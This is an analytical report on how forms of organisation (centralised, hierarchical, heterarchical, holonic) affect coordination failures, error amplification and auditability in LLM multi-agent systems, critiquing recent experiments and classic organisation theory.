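# How centralised, hierarchical and heterogeneous organisation affects coordination failures in LLM multi-agent systems

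## The organisational forms and what counts as a coordination failure

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents working on a shared task. An agent here is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop. Each time round, it reads its instructions and the results so far, picks a next step, and carries it out, often with a tool such as a web search or a code interpreter. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

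Developers split work among several agents mostly to get more of it done at once. One model can keep only a limited amount of text in view, and several can search at the same time. But when one agent needs what another has learned, that information must fit into a message, and some of it gets left out. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, call this a coordination tax. To manage the problem, many groups include an orchestrator, which is an agent or an ordinary program that assigns work to the other agents and combines their results.

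The coordination protocol is the set of rules the group runs under: who may act, what each agent sees, who decides, and what follows a refusal or a failure. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, divide it more finely into the agents and their input and output formats, the routes that messages may take, the holder of authority for each kind of decision, the timing, the method of combining outputs, the stopping condition, and the policy for failures such as a timeout or a garbled answer. They note that developers usually leave the failure policy implicit. They also separate message routes from authority, which is useful for comparing forms of organisation because two groups can send messages along the same routes and still differ in who makes the final decision.

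### One job under four forms

For example, four agents might prepare a report on solid-state batteries, with one reading academic papers, another industry reports, another patents and another the news. (This division of sources comes from an example in Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026).) If the patent database stops responding halfway through, what happens next depends on how the agents are organised. The definitions here follow *When Does Hierarchy Help?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which compared four protocols in a simulated factory.

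In a centralised organisation, one controller makes all the allocation decisions for the group. Here the orchestrator is the controller, acting as a chief editor. It assigns each of the four agents its source directly, and they cannot refuse the work. When the database fails, the orchestrator picks a replacement, perhaps telling the academic agent to search a different patent index.

A hierarchical organisation puts intermediate levels between the chief editor and the agents that do the research. The chief editor gives the technical half of the report to one section editor and the commercial half to another. The technical editor then assigns papers and patents, and the commercial editor assigns industry reports and news. The agents at the bottom still cannot refuse. Decisions pass down this fixed chain, and failures are reported back up it. If the patent search fails, the technical editor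 has no authority to reassign it to the academic agent without first going to the chief editor, even though the technical editor already directs that agent and it could probably do the search.

Heterarchical organisation has no fixed chain of command, and peers allocate tasks among themselves, usually by bidding. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Moore, 2025) describes the classic version, the contract net protocol of 1980, in which a manager announces a task, collects bids and awards the work to the best bidder. In the report job, agents would bid for the patent search based on the databases they can access, and any of them could decline it. After the database fails, the group would try to reallocate the search through the same procedure before a fallback rule applies. Wang and colleagues keep a mediator between the bidders and warn against reading their version as free peer-to-peer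 exchange.

Holonic organisation takes its name from "holon", a unit that is a whole in itself and also part of something larger. It keeps the tree of editors, but an agent may refuse an assignment, and a section editor may attempt a repair before telling anyone above. So the technical editor moves the patent search to the academic agent, and the chief editor hears of the problem only if that fails too.

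Experiments often include two looser arrangements, independent and decentralised. Independent agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs. In the version that Kim and colleagues tested, this step pastes the texts together without comparing them, so a failed patent database would leave a gap in the report. Decentralised agents exchange messages directly, and no orchestrator decides for them. Kim and colleagues have such groups debate in rounds until they reach a consensus. Heterarchical groups are similar, but they have a definite procedure for settling who does what, whereas decentralised groups may rely on conversation alone.

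| Form | Who assigns the patent search | May the agent refuse? | Who repairs the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | Chief editor, directly | No | Chief editor |
| Hierarchical | Chief editor through a section editor | No | Chief editor, once the failure has come back up |
| Heterarchical | The agents, by bidding through a mediator | Yes | The bidding procedure, then a fallback rule |
| Holonic | Chief editor through a section editor | Yes | Section editor, then chief editor |
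| Decentralised | The agents, by discussion | Yes, unless they agree otherwise | Whichever agents notice and agree to act |
| Independent | Nobody during the run; the split is fixed beforehand | No one to refuse | Nobody |

An orchestration framework, such as LangGraph or AgentScope, is software that runs the agents and passes state or messages between them. The framework does not determine the form of organisation, since Wang and colleagues built all four of their organisational forms in both LangGraph and AgentScope.

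### Where the labels clash

Authors do not agree on these names, especially "centralised" and "hierarchical". They apply both to a single orchestrator with one layer of workers under it. Kim and colleagues class that arrangement as centralised but label its orchestration policy "hierarchical". Anthropic's guide to coordination patterns introduces it with "Hierarchy defines this pattern". Moore writes of a "fully centralized hierarchy".

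Some papers separate centralised from hierarchical organisation by counting levels. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (Zhao, Foo and colleagues, 2025) reserves "centralised" for systems with one managing agent and "hierarchical" for those arranged as a tree or pyramid, and *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction. The two papers still classify MetaGPT, in which agents play the staff of a software company, differently. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* classes it as hierarchical because senior roles plan and delegate to junior ones. *InconLens* classes it as a "shared message pool" because its agents coordinate by reading from and writing to a common space. They can both be right, since who delegates and how messages travel are separate facts about a system, but they disagree because each puts a system in only one category.

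Contract-net bidding is similarly hard to classify. Moore treats it as a pattern of centralised control because one manager announces the task and makes the award, while Wang and colleagues call their version heterarchical because the bidders compete and may refuse. Moore has a point, since a group that bids through a mediator is much less flat than "heterarchical" suggests.

This report classifies systems by who makes the allocation decisions and how many levels those decisions pass through, even where a paper uses a different label. A centralised system has one orchestrator directly over its workers. A hierarchical system has at least one intermediate level that makes its own allocation decisions. In a heterarchical system, peers settle the allocation through bids and refusals, with or without a mediator. Some of the published evidence about "hierarchical" agent teams therefore counts as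 evidence about centralised ones.

### Heterarchical and heterogeneous

"Heterarchical" describes who makes decisions in a team, and "heterogeneous" describes how its members differ, whether in model, role, tools or ability. The two properties are independent, so a team can have both, either or neither.

Anthropic's research system is centralised and heterogeneous: a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 directs subagents running Claude Sonnet 4. Four copies of one model bidding for tasks would be heterarchical but not heterogeneous. If the bidders ran different models, the team would be both. An orchestrator directing four copies of its own model is neither heterarchical nor heterogeneous, unless its different role counts as heterogeneity.

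Papers differ in what they mean by heterogeneity. Zhao and colleagues attribute the variety in a group's reasoning to each agent's distinct role and context, and by that standard almost every multi-agent system is heterogeneous. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov mean differences in content policies, tool access and speed, which affect whether one agent can stand in for another. An agent that declines to discuss a topic is a poor substitute for one that will, even if both are called "researcher". A claim that heterogeneous teams do better or worse means little unless its author specifies which difference the experiment varied.

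The best-known four-way comparison, by Wang and colleagues, did not vary the mix of members. Each run used a single model (GPT-5.4, Gemini-3-Flash or Qwen-3.5), and every protocol drew its roles from the same three-level factory. The heterarchical condition tests bidding and the right to refuse, not whether a team of different models coordinates better than a team of identical ones.

### Coordination failure and individual error

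A coordination failure arises from how agents divide, communicate, check or combine their work, whereas an individual error arises inside one agent and would be an error even if that agent worked alone.

Duplicated work is the simplest coordination failure. In early versions of Anthropic's research system, the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Each search might have been competent on its own. Another common failure is the lost handoff. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) describes a phone agent that knows what format a username must take but never tells the supervisor agent, which needs that information.

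The battery report could also contain individual errors. The industry agent might add up market figures incorrectly, or the news agent might misread a page and report a forecast for 2035 as last year's sales. More careful messages between the agents would not prevent either mistake, though a check might catch it.

As a rough test, the organisation is at fault if the result would still have been wrong had every agent done its assigned piece perfectly. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous systems, points to accidents that arise from interactions among controllers even when every component works as designed. Checking each agent separately would miss these accidents.

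*ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark built from recorded multi-agent failures, defines coordination failure more narrowly, concentrating on agents that do not correctly track, interpret or respond to one another's roles, knowledge or intentions. On this account, agents often exchange messages successfully but still fail to combine the information spread among them. The definition fits the lost handoff well, but it fits less well when the agents understand each other and the protocol has no rule for when to stop.

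The rough test also leaves two kinds of case unclear. One is an error that spreads from one agent to another. Suppose the chief editor copies the industry agent's wrong sum into the summary, and nobody was assigned to check it. The wrong sum is an individual error, and the missing check is a coordination failure. Evaluators should record both because they have different remedies. A better model or a calculator could prevent the wrong sum, while adding the check requires a change of protocol.

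The other case that is hard to classify is the vague instruction. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov count ambiguous specifications as coordination defects, alongside misalignment between agents and gaps in verification. Cemri and colleagues sort failures into the same three groups. But a vague instruction can mislead a single agent too. In the semiconductor case it clearly harmed coordination, because three agents had to divide the topic and the instruction gave them no basis for doing so. In other cases the link to coordination is weaker. The share of failures that an author attributes to coordination will therefore depend a good deal on how the author classifies those caused by vague instructions.

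### Auditability and robustness

Auditability is how well a record lets someone work out which agent did what and why, and which step caused a failure. The record is usually a trace, which is the sequence of an agent system's messages, decisions and tool calls.

A multi-agent system can be hard to audit even when its trace is complete. In the battery report's log, an auditor would have to find the step where the industry agent added up its column among hundreds of others, and then establish that nobody had instructions to check the sum. Yan and colleagues describe agent logs as long, unstructured and hard to compare, and the same system can succeed on one run and fail on the next with identical inputs. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov want to solve part of this problem through the protocol. If it specifies who holds authority over each decision, every output can be labelled with the agent that produced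 it and the delegation that agent acted under. They call this decision provenance, and point out that regulated businesses may need it for compliance.

Anthropic's guide to coordination patterns warns that a cascade of events among five agents is harder to reconstruct than one orchestrator's sequential decisions. This is engineering advice from a company that builds such systems, and the guide reports no measurements to support it.

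Robustness is how well a group keeps working when an agent errs, a component breaks or conditions change. A group can handle one of these well and another badly, so calling it robust means little without naming the disturbance. For example, if four agents share a file and one of them stops, the others carry on, whereas losing an orchestrator halts the whole group. But an orchestrator that checks its workers' results may catch a wrong sum that would go unnoticed in the shared file.

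The measurements differ too. Wang and colleagues count runs that ended early and jobs left unfinished. Kim and colleagues measure error amplification, broadly how much more error a group produces than a single agent, and they calculate it in two ways. The task-level factor divides the group's failure rate by the single agent's:

$$A_e^{\text{task}} = \frac{E_{\text{group}}}{E_{\text{single}}}$$

The task-level factor is the group's failure rate divided by a lone agent's, so it is 1.25 if the group fails 50 tasks in 100 and the lone agent fails 40. The trace-level factor estimates how much extra work the agents' coordination failures cause, based on the text they generate during a run. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the task-level factor is about 1.1 to 1.3 and the trace-level factor is about 4 to 17, but a trace-level factor of 17 does not mean that 17 times as many tasks fail.

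## What theory predicts about central control, layers and local autonomy

Much of what people expect of LLM teams comes from research comparing ways to organise software agents, which began decades before language models existed. The predictions depend on whether an agent stops, as the patent agent does when its database fails, or gives a wrong answer that looks fine. Theory favours spreading control among many agents in the first case and using a central checker in the second. Consistent with this, Horling and Lesser (2005) compared ten forms of organisation in *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms* and judged none of them best in all situations.

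### When an agent stops

Malone (1986), in *A Formal Model of Organizational Structure and Its Use in Predicting Effects*, built a simple mathematical model of how firms and markets assign tasks and used it to rank four structures by their vulnerability to failures. If a worker fails and another can do the same job, the task is delayed until someone reassigns it. If a broker who assigns all the work of one kind fails, everything stops. A market in which every buyer deals directly with every supplier has no such broker, so it is the least vulnerable in the model. A hierarchy with an executive office above its functional managers is more vulnerable than a market with a broker, because a failure of the executive office also halts all the work.

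Malone could not say whether separate divisions are more or less vulnerable than a hierarchy that pools its workers. Suppose each section editor in the battery report has its own agents, shared with no other section. A failure in the technical section leaves the commercial section running, but the technical editor has no spare agent for the patent search. Which structure is more vulnerable depends on how often workers and managers fail and how much damage each failure does, so a general claim that hierarchies are fragile needs those numbers. *Note—Modeling Coordination in Organizations and Markets*, a reply to the published version of the model, also counts the opportunities a group loses when its structure keeps it from adjusting to change. A rigid group can therefore be vulnerable even if none of its members fails.

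The contract net is the classic design without a fixed controller. Smith (1980) tried it out in a simulated network of traffic sensors in *The Contract Net Protocol*. Any node with a task to hand out can act as manager. It announces the task with a short description, the abilities a bidder must have, the information a bid must include and a deadline. Idle nodes rank the announcements and bid on the one that suits them best. The winning bidder, called the contractor, can split the task and announce the pieces, which makes it a manager too. If a contractor fails, its manager can detect the failure and announce the task again.

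Smith concluded that no single node's failure can completely block the negotiation. This depends on any node being able to act as manager. If bidding goes through a fixed mediator, as in Wang and colleagues' protocol, the mediator's failure may well stop it.

Autonomy also requires more messages. Smith's nodes could decline to bid, but a bid was binding. Letting nodes refuse awards would have added at least one acknowledgement to every transaction, and many more messages if several bidders refused in turn. When nobody bid, the manager could not tell whether the other nodes were busy, uninterested or incapable, so Smith added a special reply for each case. Similarly, when an LLM agent declines a job without giving a reason, the other agents cannot tell why.

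Horling and Lesser add that contracting is short-sighted, because a manager picks the best bidder for its own task even when another manager needs that bidder more. The academic agent might win an easy news search and then be busy when it is needed for the patent search. Bidding groups should therefore cope well with losing a member but make poor use of scarce specialists.

Holonic organisation is meant to keep the chain of command while allowing local repair. Arthur Koestler coined "holon" in *The Ghost in the Machine* (1967) while writing about living things and societies. Manufacturing engineers adopted the idea after companies' attempts in the 1980s to link automatic workstations into fully automated factories failed. In *Design of Holonic Manufacturing Systems*, Van Brussel and Valckenaers (2017) blame these failures on parts that weren't designed for easy integration into a larger system.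 They responded with a research programme on "design for the unexpected".

In a holonic system, a unit that accepts a request decides for itself how to meet it. As Horling and Lesser explain, the requester then needs to know less, and the unit can adapt to a disturbance without asking anyone, as long as it keeps its commitment. But because the requester does not know how the unit will do the work, it cannot easily predict how the whole system will perform.

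Paggi, Lara and Soriano (2025), in *Structures generated in a multi-agent system performing information fusion*, repeat the opposite claim, that holarchies (hierarchies made of holons) guarantee predictability. They cite a source for this but give no argument, and in their own model nobody can determine beforehand how the holons will form. Horling and Lesser are more convincing because they give a mechanism. The same mechanism should make a holonic LLM team harder to audit from the top, since a successful local repair may not appear in the chief editor's log.

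### When an agent is wrong

In Malone's model, someone always notices when a worker fails. But an LLM agent can also fail by returning output that is plausible but wrong, and whether anyone catches the error depends on who has to approve the work.

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of approving projects when every reviewer is fallible. In a hierarchy, as they use the word, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in a polyarchy any one reviewer can approve it alone. Suppose two reviewers judge independently, and each accepts 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If both must approve, 64% of good answers and 9% of bad ones pass. If either can approve alone, 96% of good answers and 51% of bad ones pass. The hierarchy therefore stops more bad work but also rejects more good work.

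"Hierarchy" here refers to how approval works, not how tasks are allocated. A centralised LLM team is therefore a hierarchy if a verifier and then the orchestrator must both approve an answer, even if the team has only one layer of workers.

Adding more reviewers is not always worth the cost. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, weighed the benefit of extra evaluation against its cost to find the best size for each form of organisation. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, discusses the Moore–Shannon theorem from engineering, under which a designer with enough unreliable components can build a completely reliable system. Sah sees little use for it in organisations because it requires infinitely many components, and therefore infinite cost. This objection is weaker for LLM teams, since extra copies of a language model are much cheaper than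 extra managers. But the theorem also assumes that components fail independently, and copies of one model may not.

### A simple error model

In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) presents a theorem in favour of a central checker. The paper compares agent software with gene regulation and uses a lot of category theory, but the theorem needs only elementary probability.

Suppose a job has $n$ subtasks, one for each agent. Each agent gets its subtask wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the job fails if any error reaches the final output. If nobody checks the work, the probability of failure is

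$$P_{\text{fail}} = 1-(1-p)^n$$

The chance that at least one of $n$ agents fails is at most $np$, where $p$ is the failure rate of a lone agent. Error amplification is this chance divided by $p$, so it cannot exceed $n$. A checker that catches a share $d$ of the errors reduces each agent's failure rate to $p(1-d)$, which lowers the limit to $n(1-d)$.

In the battery report, $n$ is 4. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time, all four parts are right in $0.9^4$, or 65.6%, of reports, and 34.4% fail. If the chief editor catches 70% of the errors, each part is wrong 3% of the time and 11.5% of reports fail. The amplification drops from 3.4 to 1.1.

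A checker can also do damage. The chief editor might "correct" a figure that was right, or lose a section while merging the text. If it ruins the result with probability $h$, the formula becomes

$$P_{\text{fail}} = 1-(1-h)\,[1-p(1-d)]^n$$

Failure returns to 34.4% when $h$ is about 26%, and above that threshold the group would do better without the checker. The threshold falls as the workers improve, to 5.5% for the same checker if each worker is wrong only 2% of the time. Central checking should therefore help strong models less than weak ones, unless the checker also becomes more accurate.

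The word "amplification" is a little misleading, because the factor of 3.4 compares four subtasks with one. A lone agent that wrote all four parts, with the same 10% chance of error in each, would also fail 34.4% of the time, the same rate as the group. The factor measures a penalty for splitting the job only if the lone agent has a 10% chance of failing on the whole job. The model gives a reason to expect a checker to help, but not to expect splitting a job to be harmful in itself.

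Banu notes that Kim and colleagues' factors of 17.2 for independent groups and 4.4 for centralised ones fall in the predicted order, but warns against putting them into the formula. They are weaker evidence still because they are trace-level and do not count failed tasks.

The theorem also does not determine how large $d$ is. Banu reasons that a hub can cross-check the workers' outputs without extra communication because it already receives them all. This requires the outputs to overlap. The chief editor will not find a wrong sum in the market figures by comparing them with a list of patents. Even when two outputs contradict each other, the editor still has to notice.

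### Where the assumptions fail for agents that share a model

The formula holds only if errors are independent, the detection rate is constant and corrections use no resources. All three conditions are doubtful when the agents are copies of one model.

Shared errors can help or hurt, but they make the whole job fail less often at least when each worker has a separate subtask and every part must be right. If four identical workers each err on 10% of their subtasks, 34.4% of reports fail when the errors are independent, but only 10% fail in the extreme case where all four err on the same reports.

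The harm comes from correlation between the workers' errors and their checker's. A chief editor that runs on the same model as the workers may miss their mistakes because it is prone to the same ones. If its detection rate falls from 70% to 20%, failures rise from 11.5% to 28.4%, and the most damage it can do before it becomes a liability falls from 26% to about 8%. Experiments are needed to measure how closely the errors of real models coincide. This is probably the best theoretical argument for a heterogeneous team, and it favours using a different model for the checker more than mixing models among the workers. Horling and Lesser thought that diversity could make agent systems more tolerant of faults, and remarked that designers rarely treated it as a feature in its own right.

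A constant detection rate is unrealistic even with different models. A checker might catch nearly every badly formatted table but almost no false premises. It may also miss more when it reads twenty sections instead of four. In that case, $d$ falls as $n$ grows, and the formula makes large centralised groups look better than they are.

Corrections can also be wrong. Suppose the chief editor sends each faulty part back once and accepts the second attempt unchecked. If that attempt is wrong 10% of the time, 14.0% of reports fail instead of 11.5%. An agent that misread a source the first time may well misread it again, which would raise the failure rate further.

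| Four subtasks, each wrong 10% of the time | Jobs that fail |
|---|---|
| No checker, independent errors | 34.4% |
| No checker, all errors fall on the same jobs | 10.0% |
| Checker catches 70% of errors and does no damage | 11.5% |
| Same checker, but faulty parts need one unchecked second attempt | 14.0% |
| Same checker, but it ruins 10% of results | 20.3% |
| Checker catches only 20% of errors and does no damage | 28.4% |

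### What layers and links cost

Banu derives the loss of information in handoffs from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory according to which processing a message cannot add information about its source. An agent that receives a summary cannot learn more from it about the original result than the summary contains. A complete message would lose nothing, but agents usually exchange summaries.

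Banu illustrates the overhead of handoffs with a bug fix in three steps of 100 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text). One agent uses 300 tokens. Three agents need two handoffs, each taking 25 tokens to communicate and 20 to reconstruct the missing context, so they use 390 in total. The extra 30% brings no benefit unless one of the specialists can see or do something the single agent could not.

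Each added layer makes messages more likely to lose their meaning. If each relay preserves a message's meaning 95% of the time, and the chief editor sends an order directly to a worker who sends a result directly back, there are two relays and both messages keep their meaning about 90% of the time. Adding a section editor between them makes four relays and lowers the figure to about 81%.

An extra layer also adds a chance to catch errors. Suppose the section editor catches half of the errors that would have slipped past the chief editor. The error rate for each part then falls from 3% to 1.5%, and the share of failed reports from 11.5% to 5.9%. But if the section editor garbles 1.5% of the parts it passes on, the whole gain disappears. Each added check has fewer errors left to catch but can introduce just as many new ones. A hierarchy should therefore help mainly on large jobs, where one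 orchestrator cannot read everything.

Older agent systems show the same trade-off. Horling and Lesser describe an experiment by Yadgar and colleagues in which a hierarchy of agents combined readings from thousands of sensors. Hierarchies with fewer levels were more accurate because the data was merged fewer times, but adding levels greatly reduced each agent's computation.

Direct links between peers avoid the intermediaries, but the number of links grows quickly. In Malone's model, a broker between $n$ buyers and $m$ suppliers needs $m+n$ links and four messages to assign a task and report it done. Without the broker there are $mn$ links, and each task takes $2m+2$ messages, because the buyer asks every supplier for a bid. With twenty buyers and twenty suppliers, removing the broker raises the number of links from 40 to 400 and the number of messages per task from 4 to 42. The market without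 a broker still required more coordination when buyers asked only some of the suppliers, provided there were more than two buyers and each asked at least two suppliers. The burden may be heavier for language models, since every message also takes up space in the receiving model's limited context.

A group can avoid some of this traffic. Smith's announcements specify who is eligible, so unsuitable nodes do not reply, and a manager that already knows the right node can send it the task directly. Banu finds that when tools are spread among agents, the work of locating the right one can grow with the number of tools times the number of agents, and that a shared directory removes the dependence on the number of agents. Somebody has to keep that directory up to date, so efficient peer coordination tends to bring back a small central component, which can itself fail.

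All of these designs work best when the subtasks are largely independent. Smith recommended the contract net for problems that break into fairly independent pieces with little need for global information. In Banu's example, three agents spend eight minutes each on a legal, a security and a cost review, and coordination adds two minutes, so the group finishes in 10 minutes instead of 24. If the cost review depended on the security findings, the agent doing it would have to guess or wait. Groups should therefore gain most over a single agent on separable jobs and do worse than it on strictly sequential ones, however they are organised.

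### What the claims in recent surveys rest on

Recent surveys often present these predictions as established results. Moore writes, without a citation, that hierarchical organisations "were shown to improve global efficiency at the cost of some robustness", while fully decentralised "team" organisations maximise resilience. Horling and Lesser are more careful in their comparison of organisational forms. They call hierarchies "potentially brittle", but they don't mention resilience for teams, listing the ability to take on larger problems as the benefit and increased communication as the drawback. Malone's model supports part of Moore's claim, since a market with no broker is less vulnerable than a hierarchy in the model, but this result is derived from assumptions and not from observed failures of agents.

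Moore's classification of the contract net as centralised control also conflicts with Smith's description of it as a local process without centralised control. The difference matters because Moore associates centralised control with a single point of failure, which Smith designed the protocol to avoid. Paggi and colleagues repeat another author's statement that holonic designs achieve a "prodigious" reduction in data transmission, but they give no figure.

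The experiments behind the older surveys used sensor networks, factories and electronic marketplaces. The agents in those systems could not write a fluent paragraph that was wrong, so the results are a better guide to stoppages and message traffic than to undetected errors. For LLM agents, Zhao and colleagues point out that it is often hard to tell whether a system improved because of its design or because of a better underlying model. An experiment that tests the predictions about organisation therefore has to keep the model, tools and budget the same while changing who is in charge.

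## Controlled comparisons on web, finance, coding and forecasting tasks

Kim and colleagues ran a large experiment of this kind. They gave the same tasks to a single agent and to four kinds of group, and measured how many tasks each completed. The latest version of their paper, from April 2026, covers 260 configurations, each of which is one model working under one form of organisation on one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).

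### The groups, the tasks and the controls

The single agent can review what it has done. The groups are independent, centralised, decentralised or hybrid, and each normally has three working agents. In a centralised group, an orchestrator directs the workers for up to five rounds, while agents in a decentralised group debate for three. A hybrid group has an orchestrator, and its workers can also message one another.

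None of these groups has managers between the orchestrator and the workers, and none lets agents bid for work or refuse it. The experiment therefore compares central control with peer discussion and with no communication, and it provides no evidence on management layers, bidding or refusal.

The nine main models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5. All the agents in a team ran the same model, except in a separate test of mixed teams.

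The original study used four of the six benchmarks. Finance Agent has 50 questions that would take an expert 15 to 30 minutes each, such as analysing a company's earnings. BrowseComp-Plus has 100 questions whose answers require information from several websites. Workbench has 100 office tasks, such as managing a calendar or a customer list, and provides 16 tools for them. PlanCraft has 100 tasks in which the agent must craft an item in the video game Minecraft from the materials in its inventory. The April version adds 20 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where the agent fixes real bugs in software projects, and 20 from Terminal-Bench, where it works from the command line.

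Kim and colleagues kept the tools and task prompts identical. They also write that they matched compute, but their own figures suggest they did not. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the workers could take 27 in total in a decentralised group (three agents, three rounds, three steps per round) and 45 in a centralised one. In practice, the single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, against 26.1 for decentralised groups, 27.7 for centralised ones and 44.3 for hybrids.

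The token counts don't match either. The paper's December 2025 text gives an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for every arrangement. But it also reports 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents and 21.5 for centralised groups, although both completed about 46% of their tasks. Whatever the units of that measure, these figures imply that centralised groups used about three times as many tokens.

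This makes the groups' losses to the single agent more convincing than their gains over it, because they lost despite taking extra steps that may partly explain the gains.

### Results by task

The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over models. For the two coding and command-line benchmarks, the averages cover the nine models for which Kim and colleagues list results.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
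|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web) | 31.8% | about 21% | about 32% | 34.7% |
| Workbench (office) | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| PlanCraft (planning) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% | 32.2% |

The headline percentages are relative changes. Centralised groups raised the finance score from 34.9% to 63.1%, a gain of 80.8%, and independent agents lowered the planning score from 56.8% to 17.0%, a loss of 70.0%.

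Finance questions are easy to divide. One agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs and a third compares it with competitors. Centralised groups gained 28 percentage points, but independent agents, which never communicate, gained about 20. Most of the improvement therefore came from having several agents work on the question, and a smaller part came from coordinating them.

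In PlanCraft, each action changes the inventory that the next action depends on, so little of the work can be divided among agents. Every kind of group did much worse than the single agent. The hybrid group's performance fell the least, by 39.0%. Kim and colleagues suggest that messages use so much of the agents' fixed budget that too little remains for reasoning. This is doubtful, because a decentralised worker could take nine steps, nearly as many as the single agent's ten. More likely, agents that each hold part of the plan lose track of a state that one agent can follow easily.

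They also tried to express the difference between tasks as a complexity score, expecting groups to help below about 0.40 and hurt above it. The score hardly separates Finance Agent (0.407), where groups gained most, from PlanCraft (0.419), where they lost most. It is also partly circular, because one of its three components is how much groups' performance had fallen on the benchmark, which is what the score is supposed to predict.

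The web result is much weaker than the finance result. Decentralised groups gained 9.2% in relative terms, which is fewer than three extra questions in a hundred. Their advantage over centralised groups was inconsistent when Kim and colleagues tested newer models on the same benchmark. Decentralised groups led 50% to 44% with Gemini 3 Pro, tied at 48% with GPT-5.2, and trailed 40% to 48% with Gemini 3 Flash. Independent groups, which had done very badly with the older models, slightly outperformed the single agent with both Gemini models.

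The coding and command-line results are too noisy to rank the groups. On 20 tasks, a score of 50% has a 95% confidence interval from about 30% to 70%.

### The ceiling at about 45%

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent completes about 45% of the tasks. A strong agent leaves less room for improvement, while the overhead of coordination remains.

The figure comes from a regression, an equation fitted to the results of all the configurations. In the December text, the part that concerns the number of agents $n$ is

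$$\text{predicted score} = \dots + 0.063\,\log(1+n) - 0.408\,P_{\text{SA}}\log(1+n)$$

Here $P_{\text{SA}}$ is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. Adding agents raises the prediction as long as $0.063 - 0.408\,P_{\text{SA}}$ is positive, which means $P_{\text{SA}}$ must be below 0.154. The paper converts this threshold to a score of about 45%. The conversion must be approximate, since the threshold is slightly above the average and the single agents averaged 46.6%.

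The two newer benchmarks allow a rough check. Splitting the models by whether they scored at least 45% when working alone gives these averages:

| Models | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, below 45% alone (3 models) | 20.0% | 36.7% | 36.7% | 30.0% | 36.7% |
| SWE-bench, 45% or more alone (6 models) | 68.3% | 48.3% | 57.5% | 59.2% | 58.3% |
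| Terminal-Bench, below 45% alone (6 models) | 24.2% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 27.5% | 24.2% |
| Terminal-Bench, 45% or more alone (3 models) | 55.0% | 40.0% | 35.0% | 41.7% | 40.0% |

The models that did well alone did worse in every kind of group, as expected from the ceiling. Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact. With only 20 tasks, some models score well alone by luck and then look worse in groups, while models that were unlucky alone look better. Sorting the models by one set of single-agent runs and comparing their group scores with a second set would remove the artefact.

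The ceiling isn't a firm rule. Decentralised groups improved on single agents on Workbench, where single agents already completed 62.9% of the tasks. Weaker models in centralised groups gained nothing on Terminal-Bench. The large losses on PlanCraft, which is above the ceiling, may be due more to its sequential tasks than to single-agent performance.

The statistical support for the ceiling is also weaker than the paper's conclusion implies. The coefficient that tests the ceiling combines the single agent's score with the number of agents. It misses the usual 0.05 threshold both in a cluster-robust test, which allows for results from the same benchmark not being independent, and after the Holm–Bonferroni correction for testing many hypotheses at once. Its p-values are 0.105 and 0.084. Kim and colleagues call the ceiling their most robust result, but the p-values they cite from these tests,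 0.004 and 0.018, are for the single agent's score on its own. That coefficient mostly reflects the fact that tasks one agent finds easy are also easy for a group.

### What the regression can and cannot predict

The full equation in the December text has 20 parameters. Its inputs include a general index of the model's ability, the number of agents and tools, the single agent's score, and measurements of how the group worked, such as how many extra turns it took and how similar its agents' outputs were.

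Kim and colleagues tested it by cross-validation, in which they fitted the equation to most of the configurations and predicted the rest. The standard measure of success is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the actual score of a configuration, $\hat{y}_i$ the predicted one and $\bar{y}$ the average of all scores. Perfect predictions give 1, and guessing the average every time gives about 0. On the six benchmarks the cross-validated $R^2$ is 0.373, which means that the squared errors are 37% smaller than they would be for someone who always guessed the average. A measure of ability closer to agents' actual tasks raises it to 0.413.

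Yet the equation identifies the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases. These two results are compatible because choosing an arrangement only requires ranking the options correctly. Suppose the equation predicts 60% for a centralised group and 50% for a single agent, and the true scores are 40% and 30%. Both predictions are wrong by 20 points, which lowers the $R^2$, but the equation still correctly ranks the centralised group first.

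The 87% is less impressive than it sounds, because the held-out cases come from benchmarks that were also used to fit the equation. A rule that picked whichever arrangement usually won on each benchmark might do nearly as well. The paper's comparisons with random choice, which is right 20% of the time, and with a model based only on the agents' ability, at 54%, don't rule this out.

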